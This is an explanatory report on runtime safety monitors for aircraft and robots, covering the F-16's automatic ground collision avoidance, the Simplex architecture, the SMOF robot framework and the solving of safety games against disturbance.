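# Runtime safety monitors as players in a game against disturbance

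## What a safety monitor does

A runtime safety monitor is a component that observes a system while it operates and can intervene to keep it out of a catastrophic state, such as a collision. A pilot or a piece of software controls the system, and most of the time the monitor passes their commands through unchanged. Engineers have built monitors for aircraft, cars, robot arms, walking robots and spacecraft, usually because nobody can prove that the pilot or software will never make a fatal mistake. A designer can work out how a monitor should respond in each situation by treating the problem as a game in which the monitor plays against everything it does not control.

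A well-documented intervention took place over Arizona on 5 May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness while turning at more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity), and the turn became a dive with the engine in full afterburner. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). The student's instructor, flying nearby, radioed "two recover" at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, and a voice warning in the cockpit called out "altitude" just above 11,000 feet, but the student did not respond.

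The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over the controls at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). It rolled the aircraft upright, pulled into a 5 g climb and levelled off. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, puts the bottom of the dive below 4,400 feet, and Hobbs and colleagues give the remaining height above the ground as less than 3,000 feet. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled back on the stick, but the automatic recovery had already begun, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

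Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it had to recover, and compares that path with a profile of the ground ahead, built from stored elevation data. It starts the recovery when the path touches the profile, with a safety buffer added. On the F-16, it always rolls the aircraft to wings level, pulls at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is going to clear the terrain.

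This makes the intervention deliberately late. The developers measured lateness as "time available", which is zero for a recovery that would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers chose 1.5 seconds based on the results. An automatic recovery that began with less time available would come after an alert pilot had already acted, so it would not interfere with the pilot. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. A system that interferes may end up preventing no collisions, since one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

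Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, which means flying an aircraft into the ground without losing control of it. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credited Auto GCAS with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft between its introduction in 2014 and a save in July 2020.

### The parts of a monitored system

The student was the F-16's *main controller*, who carried out the training flight and whose commands normally went straight to the control surfaces. Auto GCAS was the *monitor*. The aircraft itself was the physical system, which control engineers call the *plant*. The *disturbance* was any influence on the aircraft that neither the student nor Auto GCAS chose, such as a gust of wind.

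To reason about these parts, engineers describe the system by its *state*, a collection of variables that is enough to characterise the system now and to predict how it will behave. For the F-16 the state would include position, speed, attitude and the shape of the ground below. A *transition* is a change from one state to the next. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write it for a system that moves in discrete steps as

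$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command that reaches the actuators and $d_k$ is the disturbance. They put wind, worn motors and modelling error under $d_k$. Including modelling error matters, because it means that whenever the real aircraft departs from its equations, the difference counts as disturbance and the equation still holds.

The monitor sits between the main controller and the actuators. It takes in the current state and the main controller's command, and outputs the command that the actuators receive. Its first priority is to keep the system safe, and its second is to keep its output as close as possible to the main controller's command.

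The student's blackout counts here as a failure of the main controller, not as disturbance. A monitor of this kind should work whether the main controller gives a sensible command, a wrong one or none at all. In practice, the main controller can still make the monitor's task harder. Auto GCAS could not move the F-16's throttle, according to The Aviationist, so it had to recover at whatever engine power the pilot had last set. The system may be unable to carry out a recovery that needs less power.

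A safety monitor enforces a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens, such as "the aircraft never hits the ground." *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan) uses the exact definition from formal logic, in which a property is a safety property if every violation shows up in some finite stretch of the system's history, after which no continuation can undo it. A crash is a violation of this kind. "The aircraft eventually returns to base" is not a safety property, because however long the flight has lasted, the aircraft could still return. A monitor can enforce a safety property without information about the mission's goals because it only has to prevent one kind of irreversible event at each step.

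### Alarms, verdicts and safe controllers

An alarm also observes the system, and may use the same predictions as a safety monitor, but it works only if a person notices it and reacts in time. The F-16 had both an alarm and automatic recovery. Its voice warning changed to "pull up" at around 8,000 feet, when the automatic recovery was already under way. Accident records suggest how often people fail to respond in time. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the Auto GCAS programme for the Air Force from 2003, told Shapiro that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. A louder alarm would do little for incapacitated pilots and perhaps not much for those who react too slowly.

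The US Navy has been moving from a monitor that warns the pilot to one that can take control. In 2025 its Super Hornet and Growler jets had a system that warned of an impending ground collision and gave guidance for avoiding it, but left the flying to the pilot (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers*, 2025). The Navy now plans to begin installing Auto GCAS on both types (Aviation Week, *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*). According to Briggs (2026), these newer aircraft might also let the monitor adjust the throttle automatically, which the F-16 version could not do.

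*Runtime verification* is easy to confuse with a safety monitor because computer scientists who work on it also call their tool a monitor. They write down a property and generate a program from it. The program reads the events a system produces, either live or from a stored log, and gives a verdict on whether the run so far satisfies the property. In the version that Abate and colleagues describe, the verdict can be true, false or inconclusive. If the property is that an aircraft never hits the ground, the verdict is inconclusive in level flight, since a crash could still follow, and stays inconclusive throughout a dive until it becomes false at impact.

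A monitor that only reports verdicts may give a correct one too late to help the pilot. Abate and colleagues point out that by the time such a monitor recognises that a physical system is about to violate its specification, the system may have entered a region from which it cannot avoid the violation. Momentum makes this a problem for aircraft, but often not for software, where a program can block an offending event. Masson's *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019) describes this kind of intervention as "runtime enforcement", in which a runtime verification tool delays or blocks events to keep the sequence correct. She distinguishes it from the reactive monitors of safety-critical control, which keep physical quantities such as speed and distance within limits and are the subject of this report.

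A designer could also do without a monitor and make the main controller itself safe. In controller synthesis, an algorithm takes a model of the system and a list of required properties and generates a controller that satisfies them. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error with a numerical reward, and the designer can subtract reward for dangerous behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety part of such a reward is hard to weight properly and that the method gives no guarantee in operation. They advise against adding a monitor where the main controller can be verified exhaustively or a simple controller is good enough for the task, because a monitor adds cost, components that can fail and, where security matters, more places to attack.

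A separate monitor is most justified when nobody can rule out faults in the main controller. Masson stresses that the monitor should then be independent, with its own means of observing the system and intervening, so that an error in the main control channel does not spread to it. A monitor that relies on the same information about the world as the main controller may make the same mistakes. Her examples of independent monitors include one that ran on separate hardware in a tour-guide robot for five months.

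### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a standard way to build such a monitor. It combines a main controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller, and a switch that selects which of them drives the physical system. A boundary check triggers the switch when a violation of the safety property is approaching. The monitor, as the term is used above, consists of the check, the switch and the backup controller. Auto GCAS fits this pattern, with the roll and pull as its backup controller.

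The difficult part is timing the switch, which must happen while the backup controller can still save the system. A designer can ensure this in two basic ways. The first is to compute in advance a region of states from which the backup controller always succeeds, and to switch before the system leaves it. Checking the current state against a stored region is fast, but for complex systems the region may be impossible to compute, or the computed version may be much smaller than the true one. The second is to simulate the backup controller repeatedly from the current state while the system runs, as Auto GCAS does. The simulation adapts easily to new terrain, but its forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

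Abate and colleagues combine the two. Their backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely within a known region, but the main controller may leave that region if its plan includes a verified way back. At each step, the monitor takes the main controller's planned commands and computes every state the system could reach under them, allowing for all disturbances within a fixed bound. If the plan returns the system to the backup region within a set number of steps in every case, the monitor applies the first command and stores the rest. Otherwise, it discards the new plan, follows the stored remainder of the last verified plan back to the region, and hands over to the backup controller. If the system starts inside the region, it therefore always has a verified way back, even on the step when the main controller goes wrong.

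Designers must also decide when the monitor should return control. If it does so as soon as the danger condition clears, the system can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers at the boundary, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

Simplex appeals to engineers mainly because they no longer have to verify the complicated controller. Commercial aviation rules require a manufacturer to show that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as a probability of $10^{-9}$, or about one event in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is some 114,000 years of continuous flying, so testing alone cannot establish the figure for a complicated controller such as a neural network. A proof about the monitor can treat that controller's output as arbitrary, so the proof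 gets no harder when the controller becomes more complex and still holds after a software update to the controller.

The backup controller can also be small enough to test heavily. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has one manoeuvre, and Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. This is good evidence that the manoeuvre works in the conditions the pilots flew, but there were far too few recoveries to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

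This is easier but still not easy, because someone has to model the physical system well enough to know where the backup controller succeeds, and the monitor's own inputs can fail. The Auto GCAS developers, for example, had to make sure that a fault in the inertial navigation system could not cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The system checks the components it depends on and does not start a recovery if one has failed. It then does no harm, but the pilot has no protection.

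### Three names and an opponent

Several research communities arrived at this architecture separately and named it differently. *Runtime assurance* is the usual term in aerospace and in the certification of aircraft software. Researchers in reinforcement learning and formal methods call the same component a *shield*, and shield synthesis generates one automatically from a written specification. Control theorists and roboticists call it a *safety filter* because the main controller's commands pass through it on their way to the actuators. The terms differ somewhat in emphasis. For instance, a shield often acts during training as well as afterwards, and many safety filters adjust a command slightly where a Simplex switch would replace it. All of them override a main controller to preserve a safety property, so they can all be treated as monitors.

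They also share the problem that the designer does not know which gusts will come, and may not know how likely each one is. The robust form of the safety requirement given by Hsu and colleagues is therefore that the system must stay out of catastrophic states for all time, whatever values the disturbances $d_0, d_1, d_2, \ldots$ take within a given bound. A monitor meets this requirement exactly when it would succeed even against an adversary choosing the disturbances to defeat it, because a clever enough adversary could find any sequence that leads to catastrophe. The designer can therefore treat the unknown disturbance as an opponent and ask whether the monitor has a winning strategy, a question that mathematicians had already studied for moving vehicles in Rufus Isaacs's theory of differential games.

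Since wind isn't actually trying to cause a failure, a designer could instead require only that the probability of catastrophe stay below some small number. Hsu and colleagues consider that reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner. They are more wary of it for cars, because the most dangerous events tend to be rare and extreme, and a system can look safe on average while failing every time one occurs. Modeling the disturbance as an opponent accounts for these events, because an opponent has no reason to avoid them just because they are rare.

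## Catastrophic states, warning states and interventions

To set up a game against the disturbance, a designer must specify which states count as a loss for the monitor, where the monitor must intervene and which interventions it has. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, created the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) to work these out for autonomous robots. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that they have since applied it to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. The definitions below come mainly from *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé et al., 2014).

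### From a hazard to a rule

The process starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways each of the robot's tasks could go wrong, along with the likely causes and consequences. They then restate each hazard that a monitor could prevent as a *safety invariant*, a necessary and sufficient condition for avoiding the hazard. For example, "The robot's speed must not exceed 3 m/s" is a safety invariant if the engineers judge that harm is inevitable above that speed. Monitors cannot prevent every hazard. For a manufacturing robot made by Kuka, the analysis produced 13 safety invariants, and Masson reports that the monitor could handle seven of them.

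Engineers write the invariant in terms of quantities that the monitor can observe, such as speed. A state is a combination of values of these quantities, and a *catastrophic state* is one that violates the invariant. SMOF assumes that a catastrophic state causes immediate and irreversible damage. This is pessimistic, since a robot travelling at 3.1 m/s may not hit anyone, but it gives the monitor a definite limit to enforce.

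The monitor uses *interventions* to keep the system from violating the invariant. An intervention may have a *precondition*, which must hold before the monitor can use it. For instance, the robot must be stationary before the monitor can lock its wheels. A *trigger condition* is a condition on the observed quantities that becomes true before the system violates the invariant. A *safety rule* joins a trigger condition to an intervention, such as "if the speed is greater than 2 m/s, apply the emergency brake". The rules for one invariant make up a *strategy*. Designers build each strategy separately, because a small model is easier for a person to check, and then make sure that the strategies do not conflict.

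### Why the monitor only needs to guard the warning states

Non-catastrophic states fall into two groups. In a *warning state*, a single step can lead to catastrophe, and the monitor must intervene. The rest are *safe states*, in which the monitor does not intervene.

Every path from a safe state to a catastrophic state crosses a warning state. Take any path $x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_n$ in which $x_0$ is safe and $x_n$ is catastrophic, and let $x_k$ be the first catastrophic state on it. The state just before it, $x_{k-1}$, is not catastrophic but can reach catastrophe in one step, so it is a warning state, and it must come after $x_0$ because $x_0$ is safe. If the monitor blocks every transition from a warning state to a catastrophic one, no path to catastrophe remains.

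The argument works only if the model includes every transition that can physically happen. Machin and colleagues build their models with this in mind, using NuSMV, a model checker that searches all the paths through a finite model and allows any state to follow any other until the designer adds a constraint. If the designer forgets a constraint, the model includes impossible transitions, and the resulting rules are still safe but may be stricter than necessary. A wrong constraint is more dangerous because it can remove a real path to catastrophe from the model and leave the monitor with no rule for it. As in the Simplex architecture, the main controller may do anything the robot physically can.

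Designers do add a continuity constraint. If they divide speed into low, medium and high, the speed can stay in its range or move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot jump from low to high. Without this constraint, even a stationary robot could reach top speed in one step, and far more states would be warning states.

### A mobile robot with six states

Machin and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has an arm on a mobile base and carries boxes of parts around a factory where people also work. The robot avoids collisions using a sensor that measures the distance from its base to the nearest obstacle. An arm that reaches out beyond the base could therefore hit someone while the base still has plenty of room. The safety invariant is that the arm must not extend beyond the base when the robot's speed reaches a limit $V_0$. In symbols,

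$$v < V_0 \ \lor\ \text{arm folded}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $\lor$ means "or". The robot may move very slowly with its arm out.

The monitor observes the speed and whether the arm is folded above the base or extended beyond it. The designer sets a margin $m$ and divides speed into three levels. Level 0 is below $V_0 - m$, level 1 runs from $V_0 - m$ up to $V_0$, and level 2 is $V_0$ or faster. Three speed levels and two arm positions give six states.

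| Speed level | Arm | Kind of state | Monitor's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | folded | safe | none |
| 0 | extended | safe | none |
| 1 | folded | warning | lock the arm |
| 1 | extended | warning | brake |
| 2 | folded | warning | lock the arm |
| 2 | extended | catastrophic | (too late) |

Two of the warning states are one change away from catastrophe. At speed 1 with the arm extended, the robot only has to speed up, and at speed 2 with the arm folded, it only has to extend the arm. Speed 1 with the arm folded is also a warning state because the robot could speed up and extend its arm in the same step. Machin and colleagues consider such simultaneous changes very unlikely, but their safety check still allows for them.

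The rules block all three ways into the catastrophic state. Braking lowers the speed from level 1 to level 0 and leaves the arm free to fold or stay extended. Locking keeps the arm folded but lets the robot change speed. The robot can therefore drive fast with its arm folded and work slowly with its arm out. To switch from driving fast to working, it slows to level 0 before extending the arm.

The rules also block some harmless moves. Counting staying put as a transition, the model has 24 transitions out of the five non-catastrophic states, and three of them lead to catastrophe. The rules remove those three and six harmless ones. One of the six is extending the arm at speed 1, which would only take the robot from one warning state to another.

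Masson's more careful model of braking explains why the monitor locks the arm at speed 1 instead of letting it extend and then braking. The margin gives the brakes enough time to work if they engage when the speed has just risen into level 1. But a robot with its arm folded could already be travelling just below $V_0$. If it extended its arm then and was still accelerating, it could pass $V_0$ before the brakes took hold. Locking the arm throughout level 1 prevents this, because the robot can then reach speed 1 with its arm extended only by accelerating from level 0 with the arm already extended, which is the case the margin allows for.

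### Actions and inhibitions

Braking is an *action*, an intervention that forces a change of state, and locking the arm is an *inhibition* (Masson calls these "interlocks"), which prevents one. In SMOF's models, both work by removing transitions. An unmonitored robot at speed 1 could slow down, hold its speed or accelerate, and braking removes the last two transitions. A monitor can never add a transition, because the model already contains everything the robot can physically do.

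Inhibitions usually interfere less with the robot's work, because an action forces the robot out of its current state and interrupts any task there, while an inhibition lets it stay. If brakes were the only intervention, the monitor would have to apply them whenever the speed rose into level 1, even with the arm folded, and the robot could never travel at speed 2. Masson found that SMOF returned no acceptable strategy with brakes alone. Adding the arm lock solved the problem, but a new intervention can be expensive because it may require a new actuator, a more reliable version of an existing one, or new software that engineers can trust.

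For some hazards, the monitor cannot ensure safety without an inhibition. The Kuka robot's arm picks up open-topped boxes, and parts may fall out if it tilts a box too far. At first, the monitor could only stop the arm from rotating. This could prevent the arm from tilting a box it held, but not from gripping a box while the gripper was tilted. Designers considered relaxing the invariant inside the storage area, where the parts would fall only a short distance. They also found that they could keep the original invariant by letting the monitor lock the gripper. The monitor then stops the arm from rotating while it holds a box, and stops the gripper from closing while it is tilted.

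SMOF assumes that an inhibition takes effect at once, whereas an action can take time as long as the margin covers the delay. A real lock takes some time to engage, and if the arm starts to extend in the meantime, the lock's precondition no longer holds. Machin and colleagues note that their analysis of how much a strategy restricts the robot always favours inhibitions, although engineers may prefer actions when they build the monitor.

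### How large the margin must be

A margin has to cover everything that can happen between the moment the system crosses the trigger and the moment the intervention takes effect. Masson describes this as a worst-case analysis of the system's motion and of the monitor's detection and reaction times. In the case of a speed limit, the worst case is that the robot keeps accelerating as hard as it can until the brakes take hold. The trigger speed must then satisfy

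$$v_{\text{trigger}} + a_{\max}\,\tau < v_{\text{limit}}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is the greatest possible acceleration and $\tau$ is the total delay.

Suppose the speed limit is 3 m/s, the trigger is at 2 m/s, and the robot can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The total delay before braking is 0.3 seconds, which might consist of 0.1 seconds until the next speed reading, 0.05 seconds of computation and 0.15 seconds for the brakes to engage. In that time the robot can gain up to $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ m/s and reach 2.6 m/s, which is 0.4 m/s below the limit. A delay of $1 / 2 = 0.5$ seconds would use up the whole 1 m/s margin, and with any longer delay the robot could exceed the limit.

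The result depends on the accuracy of the acceleration figure. If engineers measured 2 m/s² on level ground, a downhill slope of 5 percent would add about 0.5 m/s². The robot would then reach 2.75 m/s in 0.3 seconds, and a delay of 0.4 seconds would use up the margin. Machin and colleagues therefore treat braking as effective only under stated conditions, such as a maximum slope and a maximum motor torque. They also assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect. A speed sensor that read 0.2 m/s too low would delay the trigger until the true speed was 2.2 m/s, and the designer would have to add that error to the margin.

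A wide margin protects against such errors, but it makes the monitor intervene more often. In the arm example, a larger $m$ starts level 1 at a lower speed, so the monitor locks the arm and applies the brakes sooner. Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues (2011), in *Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes*, write that the robot's designers and safety specialists have to balance safety and availability together when they choose the margin.

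Some quantities have no room for a margin. The monitor observes the arm as either folded or extended, with no position in between to serve as a warning. Mekki-Mokhtar and colleagues developed a procedure for such cases and applied it to a robotic walker for elderly people. Designers first look for a margin on the observed values. If there is none, they ask whether the system could violate the condition briefly without harm, which would give the monitor a margin in time. If neither exists, a rule of this kind cannot enforce the condition, and the designers have to use another mechanism, such as an interlock, or change the robot's design or the way people use it. The mobile robot uses an arm lock for this purpose.

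### When stopping is unsafe

The only safety intervention in many autonomous systems is to shut down. This keeps a robot within the speed limit, but it is a poor general rule because a stationary robot can still injure someone.

In July 1984, a hydraulic robot at a die-casting company pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel safety pole. According to the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot stalled on contact but kept pressing against his chest. A colleague at the next workstation heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Workers tried the robot's hand-held controller and gave up, and the director of manufacturing then freed the man with a controller from another robot. The operator died five days later. X-rays showed no damage to his bones or internal organs, which suggests that the sustained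 pressure did more harm than the impact, although his family refused an autopsy.

A monitor that checked only the robot's speed would have found nothing wrong during those minutes. The robot had stalled while still pushing, not halted in response to a command, so the case does not show that an emergency stop would have failed. A stop that released the hydraulic pressure might have saved him, but one that locked the joints would have kept him pinned when he needed the robot to move away.

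*Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) describes a second death in the United States, in which colleagues found an operator lying on a conveyor with a robot's tool pressing down on his chest. In *Safety of interactive robotics*, Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues (2010) identified 25 severe robot accidents in Finnish databases, most of which involved a robot crushing a person against a rigid object. They argue that moving the robot away and releasing the pressure could save lives. At the time, normal practice allowed a robot to move this way after a collision only if a person supervised it.

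*Safe Robot Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Melone et al., 2024) reports that a rapid stop is still the only standardised reaction to a collision, even though it can clamp a person in place. The paper proposes choosing the reaction to fit the situation. In one reaction, the motors only support the arm's own weight, so a trapped person can push it away. In a version of the stop, the controller instead pulls the arm back towards its position when the contact was detected, and so resists the person's push. A retreating arm may also hit someone else, and the paper includes such secondary collisions among the risks to assess.

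Stopping is also unsafe for a machine that needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting the motors of a walking humanoid robot makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop is meant to protect. An aircraft can't safely stop in the air either, so Auto GCAS has to fly the F-16 out of danger.

These cases fit into SMOF if the designer models the right hazard. A state is safe only with respect to a particular invariant, so a stationary robot can satisfy a speed limit while violating a limit on contact force. For a robot that might trap someone, the designer could add contact force to the monitor's observations and backing away to its interventions, with clear space behind the arm as the precondition. SMOF's assumption that damage is immediate and irreversible is harder to apply here, because the harm from pressure on the chest grows with time.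 A time margin suits this hazard better, since the monitor can then allow brief contact but must release the person before the contact becomes dangerous.

### Safe states and the winning region

A safe state in SMOF is at least two steps from catastrophe. This is different from being in the *winning region*, which depends on what the monitor can do: it contains every state from which the monitor has a strategy that avoids catastrophe forever, whatever the opponent does.

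The mobile robot has two safe states and three warning states. In the model of Machin and colleagues, the monitor has an effective intervention in each warning state, so the winning region contains all five non-catastrophic states. Under Masson's more careful model of braking, speed 1 with the arm extended belongs to the winning region only if the speed has just risen from level 0. If the robot is already close to $V_0$ when its arm extends, the brakes may act too late. The two warning states with the arm folded are in the region under both models.

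A safe state can also lie outside the winning region. Suppose the robot has no brakes and the monitor can only lock the arm. Speed 0 with the arm extended is a safe state, since catastrophe is two steps away. But the opponent can accelerate the robot to speed 1 and then to speed 2, and the monitor cannot stop it, because it can lock the arm only when the arm is folded. The winning region shrinks to the three states with the arm folded. To stay inside it, the monitor must lock the arm from the start, even at speed 0, where SMOF's definition would leave the robot unconstrained. Guarding the warning states is therefore enough only when the monitor has an intervention that works in each warning state the system can reach. Otherwise, the designer has to work backwards from catastrophe to find the last state in which an intervention still helps.

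## The game and how to solve it for finite systems

In a *safety game*, two players move a token around a finite graph. One player tries to keep the token off a set of bad nodes forever, and the other tries to move it onto one. For a monitored system, the nodes are the system's states, the bad nodes are the catastrophic states, and the players are the monitor and its opponent. Solving the game means finding every state from which the monitor can win and a strategy that wins from those states.

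### Positions, moves and the winner

Each round of the game starts with the system in some state $s$. The monitor picks an intervention $i$ from $I(s)$, the set of interventions whose preconditions hold in $s$. This set always includes doing nothing and any combination of interventions that the monitor can apply together. The opponent then picks the next state from $T(s,i)$, the set of states that can physically follow $s$ while $i$ is in force.

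In one state of the game, the mobile robot from the factory is travelling at speed 1 with its arm folded. If the monitor does nothing, the opponent can choose any of three speeds and either arm position, which makes six possible next states. If the monitor locks the arm, three remain. If it brakes, the speed must fall to 0 and the opponent can choose only whether the arm extends.

The graph therefore has two kinds of position. The monitor moves at the states themselves, and the opponent moves at positions that each consist of a state and the intervention the monitor has just chosen there. Every play is infinite. The monitor wins if the play never visits a catastrophic state, and otherwise the opponent wins. A strategy is winning from a state if the monitor, following it from that state, wins whatever the opponent does.

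*On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis for Discrete and Dense-Time Systems* (Tripakis and Altisen, 1999) points out that ordinary verification does not distinguish a system's actions from those of its environment. A model checker normally checks whether any path leads to a bad state, and for a robot without a monitor, one nearly always does. The game separates the two sets of actions, and solving it determines whether the monitor can choose its actions so that no such path remains.

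### Why the main controller joins the opponent

In *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking*, the opponent can represent the environment or the main controller. The main controller is not designed to crash the robot and probably avoids danger by itself most of the time, but treating it as an opponent makes the guarantee hold for any main controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

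The drawback is that the monitor must guard against commands and coincidences that would almost never occur. Machin and colleagues encountered this problem with a second rule for the same robot, which can carry boxes on its base. When a box is there, the robot must stay at or below a speed $V_1$, or the box may slide off. The monitor observes whether a box is present and which of three levels the speed is in. The catastrophic state is a box on the base while the speed is in the top level. The monitor cannot control whether a box is there, so it can intervene only by braking.

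In this model a box can appear at any moment. When the base is empty, the opponent can cause a catastrophe in one move from the top speed by adding a box, or from the middle speed by accelerating and adding a box in the same step. The monitor has to brake in both states, so the robot can never exceed $V_1$, even with nothing on board. All five non-catastrophic states are in the winning region because braking works in each of them, but this speed limit makes the robot much less useful.

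The designers restored the speed by assuming that only the robot's own arm puts boxes on the base. Every box then passes through the gripper first, where the monitor can observe it. With the gripper added to the model, their program found 32 acceptable strategies. The main controller had as much freedom as before, but the guarantee no longer held if a worker broke the rules and put a box on the robot by hand.

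The less the monitor can override, the more the opponent gains from controlling the main controller. A safety filter that can replace the whole command can cancel any move by the main controller, so it plays against only the disturbance. The factory robot's monitor has brakes and a lock, so the opponent controls whatever these leave free.

### Working backwards from catastrophe

The standard way to solve a safety game is to compute the states from which the opponent can force a catastrophe. Computer scientists call this set the *attractor*, because the opponent can draw the play from anywhere in it to a catastrophic state. The algorithm has three steps:

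1. Put every catastrophic state into the losing set $L_0$.
2. Examine each state outside the losing set. Add it if every available intervention leaves the opponent at least one move into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 with the enlarged set until a pass adds nothing.

In symbols, each pass computes

$$L_{n+1} = L_n \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } i \in I(s),\ T(s,i) \cap L_n \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

Under this condition, the opponent needs only one good move, while the monitor loses from a state only if all its interventions fail.

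The result is correct because the opponent can force a catastrophe from every state in the losing set and from no state outside it. If a state joined on pass $n$, the opponent can move to a state that joined earlier whatever the monitor does, and by repeating this it reaches a catastrophic state within $n$ rounds. If a state never joined, the monitor must have an intervention there that leaves the opponent no move into the losing set, because otherwise the last pass would have added the state. The next state is therefore also outside the set, and the monitor can repeat this forever.

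Every state is therefore either winning or losing. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, stress that this is useful for negative results. If the starting state is in the losing set, the designer has a proof that no winning strategy exists with these interventions, and can stop looking for one.

The passes must end, because each one except the last adds at least one state. A simple program that re-examines every state on every pass can be slow. A faster one stores, for each state, the number of interventions that the opponent has not yet defeated. When a state joins the losing set, the program follows the moves into it backwards to find the interventions that are now defeated. It strikes off each of these that it hasn't already struck off and lowers the count of the state where that intervention was available. A state joins the losing set when its count reaches zero. The program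 strikes off each intervention at most once and follows each move backwards at most once, so the running time is proportional to the number of positions plus the number of moves, $O(|V| + |E|)$.

The algorithm also produces the monitor's strategy. For each winning state, the designer stores an intervention that prevents the opponent from reaching the losing set. This choice depends only on the current state, so the monitor can be a lookup table. In general, a strategy could depend on the whole history of the play, but Cassez, Larsen and colleagues note in *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers* that "memoryless" strategies like this one are sufficient for safety games.

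This holds only if the state contains everything that affects what can happen next. For example, if the brakes can act too late when the robot is already close to $V_0$, then "speed 1, arm extended" covers two different situations, and the designer has to split it into two states before a lookup table will work.

Cassez and colleagues present the same computation starting from the set of all non-catastrophic states. They repeatedly discard the states from which the controller cannot guarantee staying in the set for one more round. After $n$ passes, the remaining states are those from which it can stay safe for at least $n$ rounds. In one of their small examples, the set starts with two states. The first pass discards one and the second discards the other, so the controller cannot win from any state.

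Both versions spend time on states that the system might never reach. Tripakis and Altisen avoid this by searching forward from the initial state. At each state, their search explores all of the environment's moves but only as many of the controller's as it needs to find one that works, and it stops once it has a complete strategy. In the worst case it takes as long as the backward method. It also returns only one winning strategy instead of the whole winning region that the backward method finds. That is a drawback for a monitor, because a designer who wants to leave the main controller as much freedom as possible needs to know every state in which the monitor can safely wait.

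### The mobile robot solved

The algorithm confirms the earlier result for a monitor without brakes, which can only lock the arm while it is folded.

| Pass | State added | Why the monitor cannot prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| start | speed 2, extended | catastrophic |
| 1 | speed 1, extended | the lock is unavailable, and the opponent accelerates to speed 2 |
| 2 | speed 0, extended | the lock is unavailable, and the opponent accelerates to speed 1 |
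| 3 | none | the lock keeps each folded state folded |

The first pass leaves speed 0 with the arm extended out of the losing set, because the speed cannot jump two levels in one step. The second pass adds it, because speed 1 with the arm extended is already in the set. The losing set, which started with one state, now contains all three states with the arm extended, so the monitor has to keep the arm locked forever.

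Adding brakes changes the result on the first pass. At speed 1 with the arm extended, the monitor can now force the speed down to 0, reaching a state outside the losing set. This pass adds no states to the losing set, so the algorithm stops with only the catastrophic state in it.

### Who moves first

In these games the monitor commits to an intervention before the opponent chooses what happens. The order can decide who wins.

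A robot meets one person after another in a narrow corridor. Each time, the person and the robot each step to their own left or right. If both step left or both step right, they pass each other. Otherwise they collide, which is the catastrophic state. A robot that moves second can copy each person's choice and never collides. If it has to move first, an opponent who controls the person makes the opposite choice, and the robot loses in the first round.

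The two versions differ only in the test for adding a state to the losing set. Write $i$ for the robot's step and $d$ for the person's. When the monitor moves first, a state is lost if for every $i$ some $d$ leads into the losing set. When it moves second, a state is lost only if a single $d$ leads into the losing set for every $i$. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2015) uses the second test. In the corridor, no single step by the person defeats both of the robot's replies, so the algorithm adds no states under the second test, but under the first it adds the only safe state.

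Moving second never hurts the monitor, because an intervention that works against every disturbance also works as a reply to each one. A designer who is unsure of the order can therefore assume the monitor moves first. The resulting region is safe under either order, though it may be smaller than necessary. Wrongly assuming that the monitor moves second is dangerous, because the resulting region is valid only if the real monitor can measure the disturbance and respond before it takes effect.

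Cassez and colleagues, like Tripakis and Altisen, are more cautious still. In their games, after the controller chooses an action, the environment may move first, and the chosen action then never happens. Tripakis and Altisen call such an environment "faster" than the controller.

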